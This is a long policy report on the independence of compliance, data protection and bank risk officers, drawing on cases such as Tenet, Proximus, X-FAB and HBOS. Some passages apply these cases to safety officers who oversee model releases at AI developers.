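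In a September 8, 2003 letter to Tenet's acting chief executive, Grassley objected to Sulzbach holding both posts. "It doesn't take a pig farmer from Iowa to smell the stench of conflict," he wrote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tenet's Top Legal Counsel Resigns*. Later that month Sulzbach announced her resignation, saying she had become a focal point for some of Tenet's critics.

Tenet had already split the posts a month before Grassley's letter. The Los Angeles Times' *Tenet Moves to Beef Up Compliance* (2003) reported that the company had appointed Cheryl Wagonhurst as chief compliance officer, with a team of 40. She came from Tenet's legal department, and as its senior legal counsel in November 2002 she had said publicly that the company had so far found no evidence of wrongdoing at Redding. As compliance chief, she would have had to be ready to contradict that statement. Tenet's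 lawyers also continued to assert privilege over the Mercer findings after the split. A separate compliance officer can argue inside the company for releasing a report, but the company keeps its right to withhold it.

### The 2006 settlement

In June 2006 Tenet agreed to pay more than $900 million over its billing of Medicare and other federal programs. The Department of Justice's *Tenet Healthcare Corporation to Pay U.S. more than $900 Million* (2006) attributed over $788 million of this to excessive "outlier" payments, which Medicare makes for unusually costly care. The department based the total on what Tenet could afford. In the settlement, the department also alleged that Tenet had certified its compliance every year through 1998 despite knowing of improper claims. None of this shows that the combined post caused the overbilling, most of which did not involve North Ridge.

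The settlement came with a new five-year *Corporate Integrity Agreement* between Tenet and the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). Under the agreement, the chief compliance officer "shall not be, or be subordinate to," the general counsel or the chief financial officer. The officer had to report to the board at least quarterly and could go to it at any time. The whole compliance department, including the compliance officer in each hospital, had to be independent of the legal department, and Tenet could not cut its resources. Tenet could still replace its compliance chief but had to tell the inspector general in writing within 15 days.

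The agreement also required a committee of independent directors to hire an outside expert and review the compliance program every year. Each member then had to sign a resolution that the program was effective, or the board had to explain in writing why the committee could not reach that conclusion. In *OIG Executes Tenet Corporate Integrity Agreement*, the HHS inspector general called these provisions unprecedented. The clause separating compliance from the general counsel became common, and the inspector general used the same wording in an agreement with another provider, *Cathedral Health Services Inc* (2008).

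### How the case against Sulzbach ended

In 2007 the government sued Sulzbach personally over the 1997 and 1998 certifications. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sues former Tenet top lawyer* gave her title in those years as general counsel, but the court identified her as associate general counsel and compliance director. She therefore did both legal and compliance work when she signed, but did not yet run the legal department.

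The government had six years from a violation to sue, or three years from when the responsible officials knew or should have known the material facts. The six years had run out. To use the three-year rule, the government argued that it could not show what Sulzbach knew until it obtained the law firm's report on the physician contracts in 2006. It had tried to get that report in 2003, in Barbera's case, by invoking the crime-fraud exception.

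The judge rejected this. Government lawyers had known since May 2000 that Bennett had taken his concerns to Sulzbach before she signed. They had accused her of false certifications in a brief of December 8, 2003, six days before the date that mattered for the three-year limit. The judge dismissed the case in April 2010, on the eve of trial, according to the ABA Journal's *Feds Waited Too Long to Pursue In-House Lawyer*.

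No court decided whether the certifications were false or what Sulzbach believed when she signed them, so the dismissal did not clear her. In a separate matter, the Securities and Exchange Commission barred her in June 2009 over alleged violations of the rules on company reports, according to NYU SEED's *Christi R. Sulzbach*, an entry in a securities enforcement database.

The lawsuit suggests that combining the two jobs makes it hard to find out whether someone has signed a false statement, though it is poor evidence that the combination leads people to sign one. The government had Bennett's memo, Bennett's testimony and a sworn certification, and it still regarded a lawyer's report as the missing evidence. A separate compliance officer might also have sent the contracts to a law firm, but could have written their own record of the facts without having to consider how it would affect the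 company's defense.

### Penn State in 2023

Pennsylvania State University created its Office of Ethics and Compliance after the scandal over Jerry Sandusky, a former assistant football coach who sexually abused children. The office runs ethics training, manages the misconduct hotline and helps with investigations. Massey (2023), in *Penn State's new top lawyer will also lead ethics office temporarily*, reported that Tabitha Oman, who had led the office since March 2022, became the university's general counsel on August 21, 2023. She would keep leading the ethics office until the university hired a replacement. The university gave no date for the hire, and its previous two searches had taken between eight and 12 months.

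A university spokesperson told Massey that there was no conflict because "in both cases the interests of the university are paramount." This may well be true in the long run, since hiding a scandal usually does a university more harm than disclosing it. It is less convincing for the first weeks after a complaint, when a lawyer may want to limit what the university admits and an ethics officer may have to decide whether to notify someone outside it. An employee thinking of calling the hotline has good reason to care about those weeks.

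Besides giving legal advice, the general counsel's office at Penn State oversaw real estate, licensing, affirmative action, accreditation and federal contracts. A hotline complaint about any of these would have gone to an office whose head was responsible for the activity, a conflict that would have existed even if Oman had never practiced law.

Penn State could partly defend the arrangement as temporary, since someone had to run the office while its top post was vacant, and Oman knew the work. But employees could still file complaints during the search, and a deputy or an outsider could have served as acting head. Trust at Penn State was also already low. In its 2022 survey, nearly 40 percent of the employees who responded agreed that people who violate policies still get rewarded, and fewer than half of responding faculty and staff believed that the university does not retaliate against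 those who report misconduct. The office's previous leader had faced repeated allegations of misconduct and retaliation. The survey took place before Oman took on the second post, so it cannot show how the dual role affected trust, and Massey reported no particular complaint that the office mishandled because of it.

### What the US government expects

HHS OIG now advises all health care organizations to keep the two jobs apart. Its *General Compliance Program Guidance* of November 2023 advises against putting the compliance officer in charge of the legal or finance department, or under either of them. Nor should the officer give legal or financial advice or manage the people who give it. The officer should report either to the board or to the chief executive with direct and independent access to the board. HHS OIG also advises directors to meet with the officer at least quarterly and to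 hold part of each meeting without management present.

The guidance is voluntary, unlike an integrity agreement, which binds the company that signs it. It is also less strict about other second jobs. Compliance should be the officer's sole responsibility "whenever possible," but an officer may also handle patient privacy if there is enough staff for both. Some years ago, a lawyer quoted in Relias Media's *Compliance officer role poses no conflict* similarly thought that a hospital's risk manager could serve as compliance officer because risk managers already look for weaknesses, whereas general counsels and finance chiefs are naturally protective of the hospital.

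Outside health care, the main official test is the Justice Department's, which is looser. *Key Updates to the DOJs Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (Good, Dunn and Wykowska, 2024) explains that prosecutors use the department's guidance to assess the compliance programs of companies facing criminal enforcement. In the March 2023 version, the department told them to ask whether the compliance unit had "sufficient autonomy from management." In the latest general version, the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), one of the three fundamental questions is whether the program is "adequately resourced and empowered to function effectively." NAVEX's *From Healthcare Sector, a Big Push for CCO Autonomy* notes that the department does not expressly require the compliance chief to be separate from the general counsel. A company that combines the posts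 can try to persuade prosecutors that the holder was still autonomous, but this is an awkward argument to make about a member of senior management.

AI developers now have a direct interest in how prosecutors apply such tests. On December 3, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how to judge the compliance programs of companies that build, deploy or use advanced AI, which the department calls "super intelligence," according to Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect* (2026).

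### The corporate lawyers' view

The Association of Corporate Counsel, which represents lawyers employed by companies, sees no conflict in one person holding both roles. Its 2023 survey of nearly 900 chief legal officers found that 78 percent oversaw a compliance unit and 47 percent an ethics unit. Supporters of the arrangement told Massey that it saves money and improves communication. Their argument has some merit, because whether a contract or a product release breaks the law is often a legal question, and a general counsel usually has the chief executive's attention, which a separate compliance officer may struggle to get.

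Recent policy has also narrowed the gap between the two jobs. The Justice Department's March 2026 rules say it will decline to prosecute a company that discloses its own misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem promptly, unless there are aggravating circumstances. National Law Review's *DOJ Issues New Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) adds that a company can still qualify if a whistleblower goes to the department first, as long as the company reports within 120 days of receiving the whistleblower's internal complaint. A good defense lawyer will therefore sometimes recommend the same early disclosure that a compliance officer would. The two are more likely to disagree when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was when Bennett's memo arrived, or when the company could plausibly hope that nobody would find out.

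The survey figures show that the arrangement is common, but not whether it is safe. The respondents were the people who hold the combined authority, and "oversee" can describe either a lawyer who is the compliance chief or one who supervises a separate compliance chief. *Compliance Officers Should be Independent of Legal Counsel* (Kusserow, 2023) reports a much lower figure, with legal counsel overseeing the compliance officer in 15 percent of organizations. Kusserow is a compliance consultant who advocates separation. The two figures are hard to reconcile and probably describe different groups of organizations.

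A compliance chief who reports to a supportive general counsel may have no complaints. NAVEX, which sells compliance software, asks what happens when a less supportive one takes over the following year.

### Evidence on outcomes

The strongest evidence for either side would be a comparison of outcomes in organizations with and without the combined post. The corporate counsel survey does not provide this because it counts reporting lines, not misconduct. The inspector general's guidance draws on more than 25 years of monitoring integrity agreements, lessons from enforcement and comments from the industry. Much of that experience comes from companies that had already got into trouble, and the inspector general would have had little reason to notice a general counsel who ran compliance well for 20 years.

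A simple count of scandals under each arrangement could mislead in the other direction, because some companies separate the jobs only after a scandal. Tenet paid another $513 million in 2016 over unlawful referrals of 20,000 Medicaid patients to its hospitals. According to JD Supra's *Tenet Healthcare Will Pay $513 Million*, prosecutors alleged that executives had falsely certified compliance with an integrity agreement during the scheme. By then Tenet had long since separated the two jobs, so the case would count as a failure of separation. A fairer study would start before any scandal and follow similar organizations, some with the jobs combined and some with them separate, for years. It would also need a way to detect misconduct without relying on the organizations' own compliance officers to report it.

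## Europe's data protection officers: legal protection from dismissal and from conflicting duties

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires many organizations to appoint a data protection officer, who monitors how the organization handles personal data. The regulation protects this officer's job and restricts the officer's other duties, whereas an American hospital chain can ignore federal advice on keeping its compliance chief independent until a settlement binds it.

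In *Data Protection Officer (Articles 37-39 GDPR)*, the lawyer Thomas Helbing calls the officer an instrument of self-monitoring. The officer checks and advises, while the organization remains responsible for obeying the law. By 2023 more than 700,000 organizations had registered such officers, so Europe has tested these rules far more widely than the UN has tested its standards for ombudsmen.

### Who has to appoint one

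Article 37 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires a data protection officer at public bodies, except courts acting as courts, and at companies whose core activities involve large-scale regular and systematic monitoring of people or large-scale handling of sensitive data such as health information. A developer that runs a chatbot for millions of Europeans and keeps their conversations could fit either description, depending on what it does with the data, because it may track how people use the product and because people tell chatbots about their illnesses.

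Countries can add to the list. At the time of the court cases below, German law also required an officer wherever at least ten people regularly worked on automated processing of personal data, a number a small AI startup could reach. The United Kingdom's version of the regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), still contained Article 37 in July 2026.

The officer's job covers personal data. If the test the engineer's team skipped was meant to check whether the model would recite private details from its training data, the officer would have good reason to investigate. A skipped test of whether the model would help with biological weapons would normally fall outside the job.

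### What Article 38 requires

Article 38 requires the company to involve the officer in good time in every issue that concerns personal data, and to provide the necessary resources and access. The company may not instruct the officer on how to carry out the officer's tasks, so a chief executive cannot tell the officer to find a product lawful. Nor may it dismiss or penalize the officer for performing those tasks. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. The officer may have other duties, but the company must ensure that they do not create a conflict of interests.

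A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to 10 million euros or 2 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The protection has gaps. Article 38 sets no term of office and leaves the officer's appointment and pay to the company. The officer must report to the "highest management level", which a company could read as the chief executive, although official guidelines give the board of directors as an example of senior management. The officer also cannot block a decision, so the company may hear the advice and go ahead anyway.

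Article 38 also binds the officer to secrecy, with the details left to EU and national law. This differs from an ombudsman's promise of confidentiality because the officer must also monitor compliance and cooperate with the regulator. If an engineer reported a breach, the officer could probably keep the engineer's name confidential but could not easily avoid acting on the breach.

### Dismissal for another reason

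An employer who wants to remove an awkward officer can give a reason that has nothing to do with data protection. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a dismissal for such a reason in *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), although nobody established that the reason was a pretext. Leistritz, a German company, made LH its head of legal affairs in January 2018 and its data protection officer two weeks later. In July it gave her notice, saying that it was outsourcing both functions in a restructuring.

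German law is stricter than Article 38. A company that must have a data protection officer may end the officer's employment only for a cause serious enough to justify firing someone without notice, and this protection continues for a year after the officer leaves the post. The lower German courts held that the restructuring was not such a cause. Leistritz appealed, and the Federal Labor Court asked the CJEU whether a member state may protect these officers more strongly than EU law does.

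The CJEU held that Article 38 prohibits only dismissals connected with the officer's tasks, and that each country can add its own rules. But a national rule may not force a company to keep an officer who has lost the necessary qualifications or does not do the job properly. The German court followed this ruling in August 2022, according to the law firm Bird & Bird.

Under Article 38 alone, LH would probably have had to argue that Leistritz dismissed her because of her work as an officer. Under the German rule, the company needed a serious cause to dismiss her, whatever its motive. That difference would matter to a safety officer at an AI developer, who is more likely to lose the post in a reorganization than to get a dismissal letter that mentions a disputed launch. The drawback of the German rule, which some German legal scholars had raised as an objection, is that a company may have to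 keep an officer for years after it no longer needs one.

LH combined legal and compliance work, much as Tenet's general counsel had, but nobody asked the court whether her two jobs conflicted. The court also did not consider what happens when an officer's fixed-term contract expires, which was the weak point at FAO.

### The fines in Belgium and Berlin

The first well-known fine for conflicting duties followed a mailing error. A Belgian company invited self-employed customers to switch to electronic invoices and sent some of the invitations to secondary email addresses, whose owners may have had no direct link to the customer. *Décision quant au fond 18/2020* (2020), by Belgium's regulator, the Autorité de protection des données, does not name the company, but Cleary Gottlieb's *The Dilemma of the Part-Time DPO* (2020) identifies it as Proximus, the country's largest telecommunications operator.

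In April 2020 the regulator fined Proximus 50,000 euros because its data protection officer, who was also the director of compliance, risk management and internal audit, had a conflict of interest. Inspectors had accused the company of failing to cooperate, failing to account for how it assessed the risks of data leaks, and giving the officer an unsuitable position. The regulator upheld only the conflict-of-interest part of the last charge, according to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth.

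Proximus argued that its data protection officer took no decisions about processing personal data. According to the German site datenschutz notizen, the regulator answered that someone in charge of compliance, risk and audit is at least partly accountable for the personal data those departments use. For example, an audit team investigating fraud may want to read employees' emails. If the head of audit is also the data protection officer, the same person would approve this and judge whether it was lawful. According to the Report on Supply Chain Compliance (2020), the regulator saw no way for the officer to supervise any of the three departments independently.

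The regulator found a conflict even though all three departments existed to check on the rest of the company, and none of them sold anything or had launch deadlines. The Proximus decision is a good argument against an AI developer giving every checking role to one trusted person, because each checking department also makes decisions that someone else should check.

The fine was a tiny fraction of the legal maximum, which was about 78 million euros based on Proximus's 2019 turnover of about 3.9 billion. But because the appointment itself was the breach, the regulator could act without proving that the officer had ever overlooked anything. Tenet, by contrast, had to separate its compliance chief from its general counsel only as part of a settlement over improper billing.

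In September 2022, the Berlin data protection authority (DPA) announced a fine of 525,000 euros against a subsidiary of an online retail group. According to the DPA's *Conflict of interest of company data protection officer* (2022), the subsidiary's data protection officer had to monitor decisions he had made in another role. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that he was the managing director of two service companies that processed personal data for the retailer. He therefore had to check whether companies he ran were handling the retailer's customer data lawfully.

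The privacy professionals' association IAPP reported in *Berlin DPA imposes 525K euro fine over DPO violation* (2022) that the Berlin DPA had already warned the company in 2021. The fine was not yet final when the DPA announced it.

According to Lewis Silkin (2022), the regulator set the amount after considering the group's turnover, which was in the hundreds of millions of euros, and the officer's importance as a contact for many employees and customers. It also considered that the company cooperated and fixed the problem during the proceedings. Relative to turnover, the fine was still at least 40 times as large as the one on Proximus.

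### The court's test for conflicting duties

Both of those officers also held management jobs. At X-FAB Dresden, a German semiconductor company, the officer, known in the case as FC, instead chaired the works council, which represents employees in dealings with the company. In 2015 X-FAB, its parent and its sister companies in Germany each appointed him data protection officer as well. In December 2017, at the request of the data protection regulator in the state of Thuringia, they removed him because the two posts were incompatible. He sued to keep the post and won in the first two courts.

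The Federal Labor Court again turned to the CJEU, which answered in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023). The GDPR does not generally prohibit data protection officers from holding second jobs, but they may not have duties that could impair their work as officers. In particular, they may not decide why and how an organization uses personal data, because they must review those decisions independently. The court called these "the objectives and methods of processing personal data"; lawyers usually call them the purposes and means of processing. National courts must decide case by case, looking at the organization's structure and internal policies.

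The CJEU also ruled that a country may require just cause for removing an officer, but may not prevent removal when a conflict of interests leaves the officer unable to work independently. Preventing removal in that case would undermine the independence that protection from dismissal is meant to secure.

Germany's Federal Labor Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) then ruled against FC in June 2023, five and a half years after his removal. The court explained in *Betriebsratsvorsitzender als Datenschutzbeauftragter?* (2023) that a works council decides which personal data to demand from the employer and how to process them. The chair represents the council in carrying out those decisions and so typically cannot also be the data protection officer. The court left open whether an ordinary council member could hold both roles.

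FC did not owe his council seat to management, and he may well have been more willing to confront it than most officers. He still failed the test, because he would have had to review decisions made by the council he chaired. Independence from management and freedom from conflicting duties are separate requirements.

### An AI safety officer who approves releases

For an AI developer, the equivalent question is whether the safety officer makes the decisions they are supposed to check. Suppose the officer both approves releases and verifies that each one followed the company's safety rules. If the officer approved the model whose test the team skipped, any later review would have to examine why they approved it without the result. However honest, that officer would have a conflict of interest for the same reason as the Berlin officer. The question applies directly to posts such as Anthropic's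 Responsible Scaling Officer.

Other arrangements are harder to classify. An officer who may stop a release only when a required test result is missing mostly checks other people's work, but would still have to review their own decision if they cleared a model by mistake. An officer who writes the safety rules has helped define what counts as a breach.

Before a company begins risky processing of personal data, it must carry out an impact assessment, a written analysis of the dangers to the people concerned. Under the guidelines, the company is responsible for the assessment, while the data protection officer advises on it and judges whether the company did it properly. Under the same division of work at an AI developer, researchers would run the dangerous-capability test, an executive would decide on the release, and the safety officer would review both and report to the board.

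Under this division, the safety officer could no longer stop a launch. A data protection officer can accept a purely advisory role more easily because a regulator can back the advice by ordering changes or imposing fines. A safety officer with no vote and no regulator to call would depend on executives' willingness to listen. A developer could keep the power to block releases in one post and assign the later review to another, but it would have to pay a second salary.

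The test also misses some sources of bias. For example, an officer who makes no decisions but owns a lot of company stock would pass it.

### Whether the protections work

The broadest evidence comes from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. For its report *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), 25 regulators examined how organizations treated these officers. They received 17,490 replies to their questionnaires, 15,108 from organizations and only 2,382 from officers.

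Few respondents reported retaliation. Depending on the country, between 0 and 4.35 percent said that the officer had been dismissed or penalized for doing the job. Respondents reported breaches of the other rules more often. In the median country, about 14 percent said that the officer received instructions on how to carry out the job, which Article 38 forbids outright, and in eight countries the figure was above 20 percent. A median of 17 percent said that the officer took part in decisions on processing personal data, which is hard to reconcile with the X-FAB test. About a third said that the officer drafted and carried out impact assessments. In four countries, 30 percent or more said that the officer was not expected to report to top management.

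Officers gave less favorable answers than organizations did.

| Answer | Average where organizations replied | Average where officers replied |
|---|---|---|
| The officer is consulted on data protection issues all the time | 27.9% | 20.8% |
| The officer always has enough information | 54.7% | 39.5% |
| The organization follows the officer's opinions "very well" | 60.7% | 47.3% |

Most regulators approached either organizations or officers, so part of the gap may reflect differences between countries. But a separate survey of officers by CEDPO (2024), a confederation of data protection associations, had similar results. Only 15 percent of officers said that their organization always consulted them, and 39 percent said that it rarely or never recorded its reasons for rejecting their advice. Without such a record, a board or regulator will struggle to learn later that anyone objected.

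The low figure for retaliation could mean that the law deters employers, or that many officers never do anything their employers would retaliate against. The EDPB noted that most of the replies came from employers and that conflicts of interest may have reduced the number of reports. Comparing Germany, which has a just-cause rule, with countries that rely on Article 38 alone would be more informative. That isn't possible with this survey because the only German regulator to contribute figures was Bavaria's, and it approached only a small number of companies.

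Money also limits what legal independence can achieve. In the median country, fewer than half of the officers worked full time. Only about 47 percent of officers with a budget managed it themselves. One regulator warned that an officer might hold back criticism for fear of budget cuts. Enforcement has also been uneven. Belgium's regulator issued eight decisions about these officers between April 2020 and August 2023, while the Dutch regulator had not yet issued a decision solely about the officer's position.

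According to Global Relay's *Report identifies seven areas of improvement for Data Protection Officers in EU*, laws such as the EU's AI Act have led companies to give these officers added roles in AI, ethics and data governance. The EDPB wants to expand its guidelines on conflicts of interest to cover such roles. An officer who only advises on AI ethics would probably have no conflict, but one who approves the company's AI systems would often be deciding how it uses personal data and would then have to review that decision as data protection officer.

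## Bank risk officers before and after the 2008 financial crisis

A bank's chief risk officer oversees the risks the bank takes when it lends, trades and invests. Like a compliance officer, a risk officer checks the work of colleagues who bring in money, but also estimates how much the bank could lose even when everyone follows the rules. The 2008 financial crisis hit hundreds of banks at about the same time, so researchers could compare losses at banks that had organized this job differently. They could not make such a comparison with Europe's surveys of data protection officers.

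### Paul Moore at HBOS

Paul Moore, a barrister, was head of group regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS from 2002 to 2005. According to the Risk.net news report *Crosby resigns from FSA following HBOS allegations*, Moore oversaw executives' compliance with the rules of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator. His post was one level below the board, and he reported to the finance chief, Mike Ellis.

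Moore later told Parliament that he had advised the board to slow down. In written evidence quoted by StrategicRisk, he said he had known that the bank was "going too fast," disliked being challenged, and endangered its customers and the financial system. He said the chief executive, Sir James Crosby, dismissed him in 2005. The campaign group Positive Money, summarizing his testimony, wrote that Moore's replacement had no relevant experience.

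Much of this is Moore's own account, and two reviews went against him. In December 2004 he made specific allegations about HBOS's regulatory risk function. KPMG, the bank's auditor, investigated them on the bank's behalf, and the regulator, the Financial Services Authority, also looked into them. In a statement on February 12, 2009, the Financial Services Authority (2009) said that both had investigated fully and concluded that HBOS's changes to the function were appropriate.

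Neither reviewer was a complete outsider. KPMG earned fees from HBOS, and in its 2009 statement the FSA was defending its handling of a complaint that reflected on Crosby, its deputy chairman until the day before. The reviews also addressed a narrower question than whether the bank was lending too fast. HBOS needed government capital in October 2008, and Lloyds took it over in an emergency deal. According to The Independent, the merged group received £17 billion of taxpayers' money. That outcome supports Moore's warning about growth, but it does not show why he lost his job.

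Moore's position was weak by most tests for an ethics or compliance officer. He reported to an executive, and he said he could be dismissed by the chief executive whose growth strategy he was questioning. But he also said he had told the board about his concerns, so access to directors was evidently not enough. One case cannot show whether HBOS would have lent more carefully if he had worked for the board.

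### Risk chiefs who reported to the board

Moore's reporting line was common. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) states that before the crisis the vast majority of banks had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the finance chief and had no influence on strategy. The paper examines whether banks with a different arrangement lost less.

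A study of 372 American banks recorded how each was governed in 2006 and followed its stock from July 2007 to the end of 2008. The average bank lost 38 percent of its value. The researchers could determine whom the risk chief reported to at only 85 of the banks, mostly large ones. The risk chief reported directly to the board at seven of these and to the chief executive at six. The researchers compared each of these two groups with the remaining banks, using regressions that adjusted for size, capital, lending and other differences.

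| Risk chief reported to | Banks | Stock return, compared with the remaining banks | Return on equity over 2007 and 2008, compared with the remaining banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board | 7 | 24 to 33 percentage points higher | 7 to 10 points higher |
| The chief executive | 6 | 28 to 37 percentage points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |

These differences are large. An investor who put $100 into an average bank among the 85 had about $74 after 18 months, and a 24-point gap would be worth another $24. The ranges come from regressions with different adjustments, and the estimates were statistically significant in all of them.

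The weakness of this evidence is that it all depends on thirteen banks. One of the regressions used more than 20 explanatory variables for 55 banks. With so few cases, a single bank that did unusually well or badly for some other reason could shift the result considerably.

It is also puzzling that the remaining banks did much better than the six whose head of risk reported directly to the chief executive. The remaining banks probably included many whose head of risk reported to the finance chief, as Moore did. A finance chief normally answers to the chief executive, so these risk officers should have been no more independent than those at the six banks, and independence alone does not explain the difference in results.

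More visible signs of commitment did not help much. Banks that gave the risk chief a seat among the top executives had no better stock returns than others. Banks with a risk committee had lower returns, although returns were higher where the committee met more often. By the study's estimates, a committee had to meet six or seven times a year to offset this disadvantage. The result is strange if taken literally, but a committee that rarely meets may well exist for show.

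A risk chief's reporting line to the board also helps only if the directors want to hear about risk. In some of Aebi and colleagues' regressions, banks with a larger share of independent directors did worse. They cite similar findings by Erkens, Hung and Matos, who studied 296 financial firms in 30 countries, and an opposite one by Cornett, McNutt and Tehranian, who studied about 300 American banks. One explanation for the poor results is that directors had pressed their banks to earn more for shareholders, which before the crisis meant taking more risk. Such a board would have listened to a risk chief's good news about profits, but perhaps not to warnings. Aebi and colleagues still recommended that the risk chief and the chief executive both report to the board, but warned that this might lower a bank's performance in normal years.

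### The strength of the whole risk department

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, looked beyond reporting lines. They studied 72 bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, which together held 78 percent of American banking assets in 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009 they scored how strong and independent a company's risk function was. The score combined six facts:

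- whether the company had a chief risk officer
- whether that officer was an executive
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

Just before the crisis, Wells Fargo scored 1.27 and Citigroup 0.48, against an average of about 0.67. The score was only a rough guide to what followed, since Wachovia had an above-average score of 0.83 and still had to sell itself to Wells Fargo in 2008.

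The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a company's stock on its worst 5 percent of trading days in a year, which was typically 4.7 percent. Between 1995 and 2010, a one-standard-deviation rise in the score was associated with tail risk 5.4 to 13.2 percent lower the following year, depending on the method. Even at the larger estimate, the typical loss would fall only from 4.7 percent to about 4.1 percent.

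The differences were greater during the crisis. Companies with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans in 2007 and 2008, and a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a return on assets 89 percent higher, relative to the average. Ellul and Yerramilli urged great caution with the crisis figures, which came from simple comparisons between companies that may have differed in other ways.

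The study cannot confirm the result about the thirteen banks because its main score leaves out the reporting line. An alternative score that included whether management's main risk committee reported to the board or to the chief executive gave similar results. This supports the result only indirectly, because the alternative score combined the reporting line with six other facts.

The study also does not identify which part of a strong risk function matters. Neither the risk chief's relative pay nor the quality of the board's oversight, measured separately, had a significant link with tail risk when each company was compared with itself over time. A bank that only raised its risk chief's salary could not expect the benefits that went with a high overall score.

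In ordinary years, the score was not linked to stock returns. Directors who judged a risk department by the share price would therefore have had little reason to strengthen it until the crisis, when it was too late.

### Careful banks and strong risk officers

Both studies report correlations, which could arise even if the risk officers changed no decisions. For example, a bank's cautious directors might hire a senior risk chief who reports to them and also refuse to buy risky mortgages. The bank would then lose less in a crisis than its rivals, but it would have refused the mortgages without the risk chief. A reckless bank that copied the reporting line might not benefit.

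Aebi and colleagues measured governance in 2006, before the losses, so the losses cannot have caused the reporting lines. But a bank's caution could have affected both its reporting lines and its losses. Economists often handle such problems with an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only by changing the suspected cause. Aebi and colleagues said they had no valid instrument.

Ellul and Yerramilli found some direct evidence for the caution explanation. The American banks with the worst stock losses in 1998, the year of the Russian financial crisis, had weaker risk functions than other banks over the next decade and did not strengthen them any faster. A lasting attitude to risk would explain this better than learning from mistakes.

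The researchers then tried to separate the two explanations. Comparing each company with itself over time removes the effect of any constant attitude, but not the effect of a change in attitude, as when a new chief executive sells risky assets and promotes the risk chief in the same year. To account for such changes, they used as an instrument how much other companies of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. This predicted a company's own score in later years, and higher predicted scores were still associated with lower tail risk.

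The instrument is ingenious but open to doubt, because companies of similar size face many of the same pressures, and those pressures could have affected later losses directly. One example is a 1999 law that let banks expand into new businesses. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded that strong risk functions and changing attitudes probably both matter but are very difficult to tell apart. They also cite a study of mortgage lenders by Keys and colleagues, which found that lenders with relatively well-paid risk managers had fewer defaults on the loans they made. Defaults reflect lending decisions more directly than stock prices do, but careful lenders may also pay their risk managers more.

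A strong risk function probably reduces losses somewhat, but there is little evidence that the reporting line itself does. Either study would be hard to repeat on AI developers, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and they have not all been through the same crisis.

### The Basel Committee's rules

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which brings together bank supervisors from many countries, did not wait for better evidence. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) replaced its guidance of 2010 and gave more attention to risk officers. It reissued the principles in a collected set of guidelines this January. Under the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026), large and internationally active banks should have a chief risk officer on these terms:

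- **Other posts.** The officer should not also be the chief operating officer, finance chief, head of internal audit or another senior manager, an arrangement the Committee calls "dual hatting." The officer should not manage any business that earns revenue.
- **Reporting.** The officer should report directly to the board or its risk committee and be able to meet it without executives in the room.
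- **Appointment and pay.** The board or its risk committee should approve the officer's appointment, dismissal, pay and budget.
- **Removal.** The bank should publicly disclose a removal and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

Article 38 of the GDPR, which protects data protection officers in Europe, does not require employers to announce a dismissal. Requiring an announcement would be a useful addition, because nobody would have to prove why the officer was dismissed. If a bank's board has to announce that it removed the risk chief, investors and journalists can ask why this happened a month after a dispute over mortgages.

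If these rules had applied to Moore's post in 2005, the chief executive could not have dismissed him without the board's approval. The directors might still have approved the dismissal, since they were overseeing the same growth strategy. Discussing it with the supervisor might not have saved his job either, because the FSA looked into his allegations and sided with the bank. Some of the rules might not have covered him. His work was close to compliance, and although the Committee wants compliance heads to report to the board and hold no second post, the rule on disclosing removals names only the chief risk officer and the head of internal audit.

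The Committee allows a risk chief to take more part in decisions than a European data protection officer may. The risk chief can help shape new products and may sit on the committee that approves loans. The Committee acknowledges in a footnote the difficulty that a risk chief who approved a loan may later have to criticize it. Some banks therefore let the risk chief veto loans but not approve them. AI developers could apply the same rule to model releases.

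India's rules go further. According to CAalley, an accounting website, the Reserve Bank of India has the risk chief attend loan approval committee meetings without a vote. The heads of risk, compliance and internal audit must each meet the board or one of its committees at least quarterly without senior management, and the board or a committee carries out their final performance review. In both India and Bahrain, however, the risk chief also reports "administratively" to the chief executive. This is convenient for everyday matters such as leave and expenses, but a chief executive could use it to make the officer's job unpleasant.

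The Basel principles are not binding. Each country applies them as it sees fit, and the Committee's program for checking whether countries have adopted its standards does not cover guidelines such as these. Smaller banks may combine posts where they have no choice, provided the duties are compatible and internal checks remain strong. Some countries have made the advice compulsory. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *HC-6.6.4* (2018) says that a risk chief "must not" hold a second senior post, and the central bank's *Independent Risk Management Function and Chief Risk Officer* (2018) requires banks to disclose the risk chief's removal "for any reason."

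### Eight months without a risk chief at Silicon Valley Bank

Rules about who may dismiss a chief risk officer do little good while the post is vacant. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies in California, had no chief risk officer for eight months of 2022. Brasseur (2023) reported that Laura Izurieta left the role in April and Kim Olson joined in late December. The bank's senior risk staff shared the duties in between.

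Interest rates rose quickly that year, and the bank's large holdings of long-term bonds lost much of their value. In March 2023, about ten weeks after Olson started there, worried depositors withdrew their money and the bank collapsed.

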